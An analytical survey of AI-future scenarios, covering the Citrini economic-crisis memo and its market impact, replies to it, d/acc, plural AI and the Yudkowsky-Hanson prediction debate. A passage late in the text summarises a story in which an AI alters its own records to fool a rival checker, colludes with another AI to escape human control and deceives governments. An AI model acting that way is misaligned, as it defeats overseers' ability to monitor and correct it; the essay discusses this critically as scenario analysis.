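"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" (Citrini, 2026) tells a story about AI through economic statistics instead of characters. Citrini, a research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023, published it in an investment newsletter in February 2026 with the investor Alap Shah. They wrote it as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. It opens with American unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 38% below its October 2026 peak. The preface describes it as a scenario, not a prediction.

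The memo opens with the unemployment rate and later turns to bond yields, tax receipts and a house-price index. Invented news headlines give figures to the decimal point. Many of the companies are real, but everything that happens to them after February 2026 is fiction.

### From layoffs to bad mortgages

The trouble begins in software, where by late 2025 AI coding tools let a competent developer copy the main functions of a typical business program in weeks. Customers can get lower prices just by threatening to replace a product, and one gets 30% off a renewal by mentioning that it has talked to OpenAI about doing so with AI tools. ServiceNow charges for each person using its software, so clients that lay off 15% of their staff also cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then lays off 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

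Citrini gave a reason why falling sales wouldn't reduce spending on AI. A company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall by 14% even though its AI budget quadruples.

AI agents also start shopping for people. They compare every delivery service, renegotiate subscriptions and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments, which hurts companies that depended on customers' habits or impatience.

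Most of the people losing jobs are well paid. In the memo, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, and a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. The effect takes two or three quarters to appear because these households have savings. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up making $45,000 as an Uber driver, and people like her push down pay for existing drivers.

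The losses then reach lenders. Investment funds had lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing. Some of the money came from life insurers that the funds' managers owned, so ordinary people's retirement savings helped fund the loans. Mortgages are the next worry, because many borrowers who had excellent credit when they took out their loans can no longer count on the incomes that justified them.

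| Date in the memo | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | S&P 500 near 8,000; job openings fall below 5.5 million |
| April 2027 | Moody's downgrades $18 billion of software companies' debt |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The economy is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000 |
| September 2027 | Zendesk breaches its loan terms; lenders value its $5 billion loan at 58 cents on the dollar |
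| November 2027 | Financial crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment reaches 10.2%; San Francisco house prices are down 11% in a year |

Citrini described the process as a feedback loop "with no natural brake". Whether that is true depends on how many more layoffs each round causes by reducing spending, which the memo doesn't specify. Suppose each round is *r* times as large as the one before. If the first round removes 2% of jobs, the total loss is 2% / (1 − *r*), which is 4% when *r* is 0.5 and 10% when *r* is 0.8. The loop has no limit only if *r* is 1 or more.

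Citrini estimated how much layoffs reduce spending, but not how many further layoffs a given fall in spending causes. Unemployment was about 4.3% when the memo appeared, so it would have to rise about six percentage points to reach 10.2%. A first round of layoffs that added three points would produce that rise with *r* at 0.5, even though a brake would make each round half the size of the last. Unemployment might continue to rise even with that brake, because better AI could keep starting new rounds.

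### How much the memo moved share prices

The memo appeared on a Sunday. On Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Several companies in the memo fell much further. DoorDash, the memo's main example of a business built on habit, lost 6.6%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Stock Market Update* recorded falls of 7.2% for American Express and 8.9% for the investment firm KKR.

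Commentators disagreed about how much the memo contributed to the selling. TheStreet Pro called it the primary reason. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman wrote only that it may have played a role, and compared it to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners by imitating a news broadcast.

There was plenty of other bad news. President Trump had announced over the weekend that he would raise a new tariff from 10% to 15%. IBM fell 13% after reports that Anthropic's Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old business language. The investment firm Blue Owl had recently limited withdrawals, which worried investors in similar firms. The timing also fits poorly with the simplest explanation, that the memo caused the fall. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted that the S&P 500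 opened roughly flat that Monday and briefly rose, though the memo had been online since the day before.

Investors were already nervous about AI. On 12 February, ten days before the memo, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold companies that AI might harm, according to Fortune (2026). The memo influenced the market, but van Geelen said he had written it partly to make sense of earlier falls in software and finance shares (Odd Lots podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*, 2026).

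DoorDash is the best evidence that the memo had an effect. Its shares fell 5.6 percentage points more than the S&P 500, though tariffs, COBOL and limits on withdrawals have little to do with food delivery. KKR is weaker evidence because of the news about Blue Owl. The memo probably moved the share prices of some companies it named, but nobody can say how much of the index's 1% fall it caused.

### Citadel Securities' reply

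Two days after the memo appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a reply by Flight (2026). Flight began with the actual unemployment rate, 4.28%, then pointed out that advertisements for software engineering jobs had risen 11% in a year. A survey of American adults also found that the share using generative AI for work every day had been fairly stable, which was hard to reconcile with imminent mass replacement of workers.

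These figures were evidence against the idea that a collapse had already begun. They were weaker evidence about 2027, because in the memo, advertisements for white-collar jobs do not fall sharply until the end of 2026. Layoffs start early that year and hiring is weak throughout, but the job market softens without collapsing.

Flight argued more broadly that AI might improve itself quickly without businesses adopting it quickly. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Van Geelen agreed that fast improvement does not guarantee fast adoption, but thought the S-curve measured the wrong thing, because it counts how many people use AI and he was more concerned with how much each user can hand over to it. He asked whether spellcheck had followed an S-curve, given that it appeared in software people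 already had.

This was a fair answer to the survey, because somebody who uses AI every day to tidy an email, and a year later to do most of a colleague's job, is a daily user both times. But unlike spellcheck, AI that does a colleague's job requires a company to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Flight expected that liability, regulation and the work of reorganising a company would slow the replacement of staff even after the software was available.

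He also expected computing costs to slow automation. Replacing white-collar work would take orders of magnitude more computing than people were using, and the extra demand would raise the price of computing. Companies stop automating a task once it costs more to do by computer than with human workers.

The strength of this brake depends on how much cheaper AI is than human labor to begin with. In the memo, an AI agent costing $200 a month does the work of a $180,000 product manager. At $2,400 a year, the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before the manager became cheaper. Van Geelen thought the cost of a given mental task had fallen perhaps 10- to 30-fold over the previous year. Flight's brake would therefore matter most for tasks that AI did only slightly more cheaply than people, or if $200 greatly understated the cost of doing a whole job.

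Flight concluded that a lasting collapse in demand would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of workers, no response from governments, little new investment and unlimited computing power. Other economists also criticized the memo. Noah Smith called it a scary bedtime story, and the Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) quotes Tyler Cowen as saying that "very little is based on sound macroeconomics".

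Van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of perhaps 10–15%, which made it partly a forecast, and a betting market on it soon opened. But he didn't specify how much of the memo had to come true, and a recession in 2027 is far more likely than a recession combined with a Zendesk default and 10.2% unemployment on a particular morning.

Shah was more interested in preventing the scenario. In Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), he called for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses. He and Flight disagreed less about policy than their tone suggested. Flight expected democracies to respond if AI displaced enough workers, while in the memo Congress is still arguing about how to respond when unemployment passes 10%.

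### High output and little benefit to people

Citrini used the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households. Flight objected that somebody has to buy whatever an economy produces. If output rises while workers spend less, investment, government spending, exports or other people's consumption must be rising.

An invented economy without foreign trade shows what this rules out.

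| | Before | Recession | Hollow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Investment | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Government purchases | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total output | 100 | 90 | 105 |

Households cut their spending by 10 in both cases. In the recession, nothing replaces that spending, so output falls. In the other case, companies spend their extra profits on data centres and power stations, and output grows. Flight was right that an economy can't be in both cases at once, and the memo sometimes describes one that is. The two quarters of falling GDP it describes in 2027 are consistent with accounting rules. But Citrini wrote of 2028 that "The output is still there", without explaining who was buying it.

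The last column shows a hollow economy, one with high output and little benefit to people. If its investment grows by 15% a year and everything else stays the same, after five years investment will have doubled to about 60 and total output will be about 135. GDP will have grown by roughly 5% a year, but households will be spending no more than they were at the start.

In the 2026 model by Growiec and colleagues, AI systems that keep and reinvest their earnings can sustain growth without human customers. Such growth is harder to sustain in an economy that people still own, because investors normally expect to sell something to somebody eventually.

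Flight showed that lower wages need not cause a collapse in demand, since profits can be invested, taxed or spent, but he did not show that displaced workers would receive any of the money. Shah's tax addresses this more directly. If the government in the example took 10 of the 30 going into investment and gave it to households that spent it, their spending would return to 70 with output still at 105.

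A milder version of the same problem has happened before. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period around the start of the nineteenth century when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. It is a useful precedent for decades of unequal growth, but not for a crash within two years.

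Citrini's method of listing precise statistics can make opposite endings look like the result of a calculation. Bloch's memo *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* uses the same method and starts from the same premise, with nearly the same preface, but concludes that abundant AI is good for the economy.

### Stories ordered by institutions, years or a grid

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treated institutions as the main influence on AI's future. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They distinguished between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, which is usually the slowest stage.

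Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known example is factory electrification. Owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned the factory and reorganised the work, which took decades. In hospitals, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it on real patients. Narayanan and Kapoor expected experiences like this to make high-risk fields cautious.

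For Narayanan and Kapoor, then, the pace of change depends on when hospitals, courts and employers are ready, and a better model may change very little in the year it is released. They expected many jobs to shift towards supervising AI. Citrini could therefore agree with them about what AI will be able to do in 2028 and still expect a very different unemployment rate. They disagree about whether competition will force companies to reorganise within months. Factory owners who were slow to electrify had rivals who were also slow, but Citrini's software companies face new competitors that have no old way of working to give up.

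Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) is a chronicle in three parts, which run to 2027, 2030 and 2040. Ordering events by date lets Laine follow technology, work and politics side by side without making each event the cause of the next. It also makes the account hard to summarise as one argument. A reader who rejects one development has to work out how much of the following decade depended on it, whereas Citrini's loop stops if any one link breaks.

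The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, organised its scenarios around two questions: whether AI advances fast or gradually, and whether control of it is centralised or decentralised. By these criteria, *AI 2027* describes a fast, centralised future, and *AI as Normal Technology* describes a gradual, decentralised one. The Citrini memo's scenario is fast and mostly decentralised, because no single company's decision starts the layoffs or could stop them.

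A grid like this is useful to a government because it separates speed from concentration, so a policy can be checked against each combination. A policy that works in only one corner is risky. The grid's weakness is that a world can move from one corner to another, and the two questions alone don't show what causes the move. In Veld's reworking of *AI 2027*, for example, a close race among several developers ends within a year in something close to a singleton.

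### What the totals leave out

The unemployment rate doesn't capture some of the harm in Citrini's story. The product manager who becomes an Uber driver loses three-quarters of her income but doesn't count as unemployed because she has a job. National averages also don't show where losses fall. In the story, house prices drop sharply in San Francisco and Seattle while the national share of borrowers behind on their mortgages stays within its normal range.

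Labour's share of GDP is more informative, and it falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. Total pay would drop by about 18% if output stayed the same, but would not drop if output grew by 22%. The figure does not show whether everyone took a small cut or a few million people were ruined, or whether the workers who lost pay owned shares.

The people who gain appear only briefly. They are mainly the owners of computing power and the founders and early investors of AI companies. Taiwan and South Korea also do well from selling hardware. India loses much of its income from software services, and its currency falls 18% in four months. The American unemployment rate does not measure these gains or India's losses.

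The memo covers resistance in one paragraph. Protesters blockade the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks, and their numbers are growing when the memo ends. Citrini didn't explore whether the protesters might frighten Congress into acting or persuade companies to slow down. Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios treat society as passive applies here too, even though this scenario includes a protest movement.

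The hardest thing to see in Citrini's memo is who decided anything. Citrini described each company's layoffs as rational and the combined result as catastrophic, much as Critch did with boards that stop supervising their software, and called time "the real villain". But in a headline from November 2027, insurance regulators in New York and Iowa make an important decision. They move to make life insurers hold more capital against risky private loans. The insurers must then raise money or sell assets in a market that is already seizing up, and the crash comes the same month. The regulators had good reasons, and waiting might have made the losses worse. Still, particular officials chose when to act, and a story told from their point of view would have had a decisive moment.

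## Hopeful futures with many AIs: defensive accelerationism and plural AI, 2023 to 2026

Most of the multipolar futures described so far end badly for ordinary people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to work out how one could go well. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he responded to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology and to "effective accelerationism", a movement to speed up technology in general. Buterin agreed that delay does harm, pointing out that life expectancy rose so much over the past century that even the world wars look like brief dips on the chart. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed.

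Buterin's alternative is defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. It would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, and that don't depend on a central authority. Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that this combines ideas people often treat as opposites, such as slowing down and going faster.

### How easy defence spreads power

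Buterin's main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions and many residents couldn't name the president. He thinks such a loose government is possible partly because mountains make the country hard to invade. Nothing similar developed on the open Eurasian steppe, which had no such protection. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he argued that where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest take control, or until someone offers protection and never gives up that role.

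Technology could do what the mountains did. Buterin divides the possibilities into four fields.

| Field | Defences he favours | What they make less necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Air filtering, early detection, vaccines that local hospitals can make | Lockdowns and vaccine mandates |
| Computer security | Secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate programs from the rest of the device | Invading people's privacy to catch hackers |
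| Information | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings | Fights over censorship |
| Physical resilience | Satellite internet, ways of living without long supply chains | Relying on distant suppliers in a war |

Computer security and information are separate fields because people can usually agree that a hacker is the attacker but often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, therefore favours corrections that users from across the political spectrum find helpful.

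Making defence easier does not always spread power. Medieval castles were excellent defences, but they also helped lords dominate the people outside them. Buterin says he wants Swiss rather than feudal defence, so it matters who owns the technology and who can copy it. Balvi, a fund he supports for work on airborne disease, requires its projects to be open source.

### A pandemic in 2042

Buterin's follow-up includes a short story about a new virus in 2042. Monitoring of sewage and social media helped people stop the previous two outbreaks early, but this time prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. A day after scientists sequence the virus, an update lets pocket air testers detect it in a single breath. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Most people rely on the air filters already in their buildings. Someone with an immune condition has an AI assistant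 that runs on their own device and recommends only restaurants with clean air.

About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester finds the virus nearby and stay home if they test positive. Two months later the outbreak is over.

A hypothetical example shows how these measures combine. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtering cuts transmission by 45%. Suppose also that the 60% of people who use testers and masks each spread 70% less, which cuts transmission by a further 42%.

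| Measures | New infections per case | New cases after ten rounds, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| Filtering only | 1.65 | 15,000 |
| Testers and masks only | 1.74 | 25,000 |
| Both | 0.96 | 64 |

The two measures stop the outbreak only when combined, and even then it shrinks slowly. If each round of infection lasts five days, cases take almost 80 days to halve, so the virus would not disappear in two months as it does in the story. For 1,000 cases to fall below one in that time, each case could infect only about 0.56 others. If there were only 20 cases at the start, 0.78 would be low enough. Weaker measures can therefore work if the outbreak is detected early, but a country that misses the first weeks may need the compulsion that Buterin hopes to avoid.

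Air filters also protect people who ignore all the advice, and they work against an airborne virus that nobody predicted. They are hard to fund because a building's owner pays for them while everyone benefits. Buterin has experimented with ways to fund such public goods without a central planner. In one scheme, jurors compare the importance of a small random sample of projects, and competing AI models fill in the remaining comparisons. The mixture of models that best matches the jurors' answers determines how the money is divided.

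### Buterin's doubts about rival AIs

Buterin was enthusiastic about spreading power, but he did not expect a balance among many superintelligent AIs to last. He had watched Ethereum's developers try to prevent any one program from running most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. Many markets tend towards monopoly, and an AI that improves itself could pull ahead faster than anyone could respond.

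Buterin thinks even a stable balance might leave people as pets, which is how he sees the humans in Banks's Culture novels. He also expects societies that let AI make decisions to outcompete those that insist on human control. He therefore favours AI that people use as a tool, then brain-computer interfaces, and eventually merging human and machine minds. This would keep people involved, but the technology it needs may arrive long after superintelligence.

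Safety researchers raised the same problem about d/acc as a whole, because air filters and secure computers might take decades to spread, while superintelligence could be six years away. Buterin considered this the strongest criticism of his 2023 essay, and in 2025 he suggested two ways to gain time.

The first is legal liability for people who use, supply or develop AI that causes harm. He would also consider holding owners liable for equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give everyone a reason to secure their machines. He admitted that liability would not restrain armies, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster.

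The second, for use if liability is not enough, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need a permit signed by three international bodies each week to keep working, and each permit would have to cover every chip. So even Buterin's decentralised future could have a decisive moment if one of the three refused to sign. Whoever controls this mechanism could threaten to stop the AI industry, and the plan depends on the three bodies staying independent of one another, though Buterin thinks the mechanism's mere existence would do little harm.

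### Daily life in *AI Pathways*

Buterin offered principles and one short story. *AI Pathways*, written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers and published by the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, describes two scenarios more fully. Petrini and Erkers interviewed Buterin and more than twenty other people. One scenario follows d/acc, and the other, "Tool AI", describes powerful systems that assist people without acting on their own. The institute's announcement, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, presents both as plausible futures for 2035, not as predictions or endorsements.

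In the d/acc scenario, neighbourhoods own solar panels and batteries. They stay connected to the main grid and earn money by storing power when it is cheap and selling it when demand is high. If the grid fails, they disconnect and run on their own. AI software moves demand between the grid, community batteries and electric cars. Local farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their time among universities, open-source projects and companies, so no single employer controls their careers, and they use prediction markets to test their findings.

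No laboratory wins in this world, and the description is mostly about communities, power grids and careers. Some people still lose out, because rich communities can afford backup power for several days while poorer ones remain exposed to every failure.

A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post objected that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of electricity, that growing food under artificial light is inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialise. The commenter liked the idea that successful projects sell services to the grid instead of trying to leave it. These criticisms are useful, and readers could make them only because Petrini and Erkers were specific.

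The Tool AI scenario keeps more of today's institutions. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets, and pay dividends to citizens. Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred this future, at least in the near term. This surprised the same commenter, whose own survey on the forum had found that only one of 39 people wanted to ban AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim stage that would keep open the option of building more general AI later.

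Both scenarios describe a decentralised society better than they explain why no company, army or state would take it over. The Tool AI scenario depends on developers holding back from building agents, and Gwern had argued years earlier that competition makes this difficult.

### Plural AI and the arguments of 2026

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and investor who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, calls for "plural AI", meaning that almost everyone should have access to powerful models from many developers. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts this with a single superintelligence, which the most trustworthy people would have to build before anyone else did. Naam expects accidents and crimes in a plural world, and compares its messiness to that of democracy. But he thinks that concentrated power caused some of the worst disasters of the last century, and that the fear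 of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments. He therefore argues that anyone who wants to concentrate AI has to provide very strong evidence.

History supports Naam less than he suggests. Dictators have done enormous harm, but no society has ever included a superintelligence, so the success of plural societies doesn't show that they would survive dozens of superintelligences. A reader, Rod Deyo, made a similar point by asking him to imagine a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

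Naam gave more of his reasoning in a November interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). His family left Egypt when he was three, and he grew up with stories of how its dictatorship lied to people. He thinks AI has no natural monopoly, since customers can switch models easily. In his view, competition among several companies that keep their models private already reduces the danger of monopoly, and models that anyone can download reduce it further. He said he would change his mind if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Much of his disagreement with safety researchers is about how likely that is.

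Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also opposes concentrating AI in one system. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he told staff in October 2026 about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on, which would make that firm a singleton by force. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview published the same month by the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), he admitted that AI companies had done a poor job of explaining why the technology is worth its dangers. He said many people see a future in which they have no job and no control over their lives.

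The argument then turned to how much control people should give AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and thought in many cases it should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, argued for keeping humans in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, from letting it govern society.

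All three men have commercial interests in these positions. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic would each lose badly if a rival built the only superintelligence, and each gains if customers think its competitors are careless about human control. Their leaders' public statements are therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a large lead.

Plural AI also doesn't guarantee that people make the decisions. A hundred companies could each hand their decisions to a different AI, leaving people with very little influence. Amodei's distinction doesn't fully answer this worry, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control of society through many delegated tasks.

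### When attack is cheaper than defence

Naam argues that wide access to AI makes the world safer because defenders need it to find weaknesses in their own systems. This argument depends on how fast defenders can fix the weaknesses they find.

Suppose attackers take 100 days to find a flaw in a hospital's software. Defenders take 60 days to find it and 30 to install a repair, so they finish ten days ahead. Now give both sides an AI that finds flaws ten times faster. The attackers need 10 days, while the defenders need 6 days plus the same 30 for installation, which leaves the hospital exposed for 26 days. Equal access to the AI has helped the attackers because it sped up the search but not the repair.

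If the defenders get the AI 30 days early, they finish four days before the attackers. This example, with its invented figures, supports giving defenders wide access, but giving it to them before attackers. Buterin's proposal to make equipment owners liable would help with the slow step by giving the hospital a reason to install repairs quickly.

Altman said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that people had barely begun using AI to search existing software for flaws, and that they greatly underestimated how many serious ones there were. But he also thought AI would make it practical to rebuild basic systems such as routers and operating systems, which would have seemed insane two years earlier. If he is right, attackers could have the advantage for a few dangerous years and then lose it.

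Biological attacks are harder to defend against than attacks on software, because people can't be protected with an update. Buterin proposes installing defences such as air filters before an attack. His examples of past success, such as clean air in London and the recovery of the ozone layer, are less reassuring, because people lived with that damage for years before repairing it, whereas an attack that killed nearly everyone would leave no second chance.

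The extreme case of easy attack is the "dominance doctrine", as Behrens, Alfour and Miotti call it in a survey of expert opinion. It holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise all its opponents' defences with little effort. If the doctrine is true, neither d/acc nor plural AI can last beyond that point, however widely people have shared earlier models.

### AIs that check, join or fight one another

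Naam would like developers to use one another's AIs to check their own. Suppose that each advanced AI has a 70% chance of being safe, independently of the others. With three AIs, the chance that at least one is safe rises to 97%, but the chance that all of them are safe falls to 34%. Whether several AIs are better than one therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence. Several are better if a safe AI can protect people from a dangerous one, but worse if a single dangerous AI can do irreparable harm. In practice, the chances would not be fully independent, because developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes.

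*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the January 2026 story from the AI Futures Project in which three AIs eventually divide up space, includes a detailed version of such a check. After the leak about OpenBrain's Agent-4, the president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's Elara-3 to test each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it points out everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, judging that it is probably misaligned.

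The check partly works, because the rival AI gives officials more reason to act. But it comes too late, because Agent-4 has already allied itself with Deep-1, the leading Chinese model, in a kind of corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two work side by side throughout the Chinese company, so that neither can easily betray the other.

Drexler hoped that AIs with different training would find it hard to collude. These two AIs come from different developers but cooperate because both want to escape human control. Rivalry among states also makes other governments more willing to accept Agent-4's help. They fear being left behind, and Agent-4 tells them that the Americans shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

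Veld wrote both AIs as misaligned, so the story can't show how likely such an alliance is. It does show that Naam's proposal needs records that the AIs can't alter, and needs every country to refuse to shelter any AI that fails the test.

If AIs don't collude, they may fight, as the automated defence systems do in Critch's flash war. While two AIs are closely matched, human support could decide which wins. But people would have to know which AI deserved their support, and Veld's scientists could not tell.

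Veld also shows competition weakening safeguards. Elaris, which makes Elara-3, at first keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text so that people can monitor it. It falls behind its rivals despite having more computing power, and eventually adopts their faster, unreadable method. Another company, NeuroMorph, takes its model off the market after faulty code kills four hospital patients, and raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. It still can't rule out that its next model is hiding bad behaviour, but it starts using the model internally because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

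This part of the story also gives pluralists some encouragement, because a second careful company makes the first one safer. Elaris switches only after using NeuroMorph's research on interpreting a model's reasoning, and Elara-3 looks more trustworthy with each further test. But the least careful company still determines how fast both of them move.

### A plural world made by treaty

The AI Futures Project proposed a way to control that pace in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which its announcement calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios reported that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. Developers would have to reveal everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work.

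The resulting world looks somewhat like the one Naam wants. But d/acc tries to keep power spread out by making defence easier, whereas Plan A relies on a treaty that either the US or Chinese government could block by refusing. Naam's plural world needs no such agreement, so it is easier to start, but nobody would be able to slow it down.

Much of the criticism under the announcement concerned openness. One commenter feared that researchers would find a way to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, which limits on data centres could not stop. The commenter wanted to restrict what researchers may publish, arguing that most progress in AI has come from people sharing their discoveries. Another thought that about 90% of improvements in algorithms depend on large amounts of computing, so limits on data centres would slow those improvements too. One of the plan's authors replied that restrictions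 on publishing would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers.

Secrecy would create another problem, because if only the two governments knew of an efficient method, each could run a superintelligence without telling the other. Openness makes such cheating less useful but also gives the method to everyone else.

One reader pointed out that the plan expects the treaty to fall apart eventually, so its value depends on what people do with the extra years. The plan would devote much of that time to making AI safe. Buterin would also use it to strengthen defences, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now.

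## How the older futures compare with the language-model era

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Drexler described advanced AI before language models were good enough to do much work. Some of their claims are about machines that nobody has built yet, but others are about how AI would develop before then, and people can now compare those with what happened.

1a3orn's *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scored predictions from the 2008 debate. To avoid picking only good or bad predictions, 1a3orn, a LessWrong author, drew them only from the roughly 700-page collected debate. 1a3orn scored only claims on which the following 15 years had provided strong evidence, and judged them by how surprising those years would have been to each man's believers. For example, Yudkowsky won the point if someone who believed Hanson would have found those years much stranger than someone who believed Yudkowsky would have.

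### The score in 2023

Yudkowsky won two points. The first was about Cyc, the hand-entered database of common sense that Hanson admired. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in such a system with a random string and seeing what it could still do. He thought this would show that Cyc contained no knowledge of the world apart from a little mathematics. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind. The second was about emulations, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely than hand-written AI to come first. 1a3orn counted this as a small win, because both men had given very wide ranges of dates.

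Hanson won three of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had expected AIs to have trouble sharing what they learned, and improvements in one project to do little for others. Most developers settled on neural networks, largely of one design, the transformer. Improvements to the transformer help with speech, images and text, and developers can adapt a network trained for one job to another.

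Hanson's third point was about computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power that researchers used for training runs doubled about every six months, an increase of about 65,000 times.

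1a3orn found two other disputes too vague to judge. One was whether AI would need the knowledge people have accumulated. The other was whether progress would come from a few deep insights, which Yudkowsky once put at about ten, or from many small ones. Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done slightly better, but accepted that different weightings could produce anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

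### Objections to the score

Yudkowsky thinks he was closer to right than Hanson. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, and he took this as evidence that AI's need for human knowledge would do little to prevent rapid progress. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without human knowledge. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II did need human games to begin its training, and language models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written.

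Yudkowsky also claimed GPT-3 as support, because one fairly simple network could handle many subjects. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the collected debate for this argument and didn't find it, but Yudkowsky did argue there that an AI that could do biology research could probably learn many other jobs.

A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought it scored Hanson too generously on this subject. Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc suggests that he expected each skill to need its own engineering, in which case language models should have greatly surprised him. This is the strongest objection. Hanson won most of his points on how progress spreads, but Yudkowsky's expectations were closer on what sort of machine would result.

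Other readers disputed the points about sharing. Averaging the weights of two networks can combine their abilities, but generally only if they began training together from the same starting point. One reader doubted that there was any easy way to give each of two models a fact that only the other had learned. Another observed that developers mostly train new systems without reusing the old ones, which Yudkowsky's view predicts better than Hanson's.

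In a similar argument about computing power, one reader suggested that sending recent research papers back to 2008 would have sped up AI more than sending back recent chips. That may be true, but researchers discover better algorithms partly by running experiments on a lot of hardware, so the two are hard to separate.

The comparison may also be premature, because Yudkowsky's main prediction was about what happens after an AI becomes good enough at improving itself. The years before that might look ordinary even if he is right.

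### Rivals a few months behind

In the first half of 2026, the leading AI project was not pulling away from the others, though it should have been by then if improvements stayed inside one project. The best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each released between February and April scored between 155 and 159 on a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, with overlapping margins of error.

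Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

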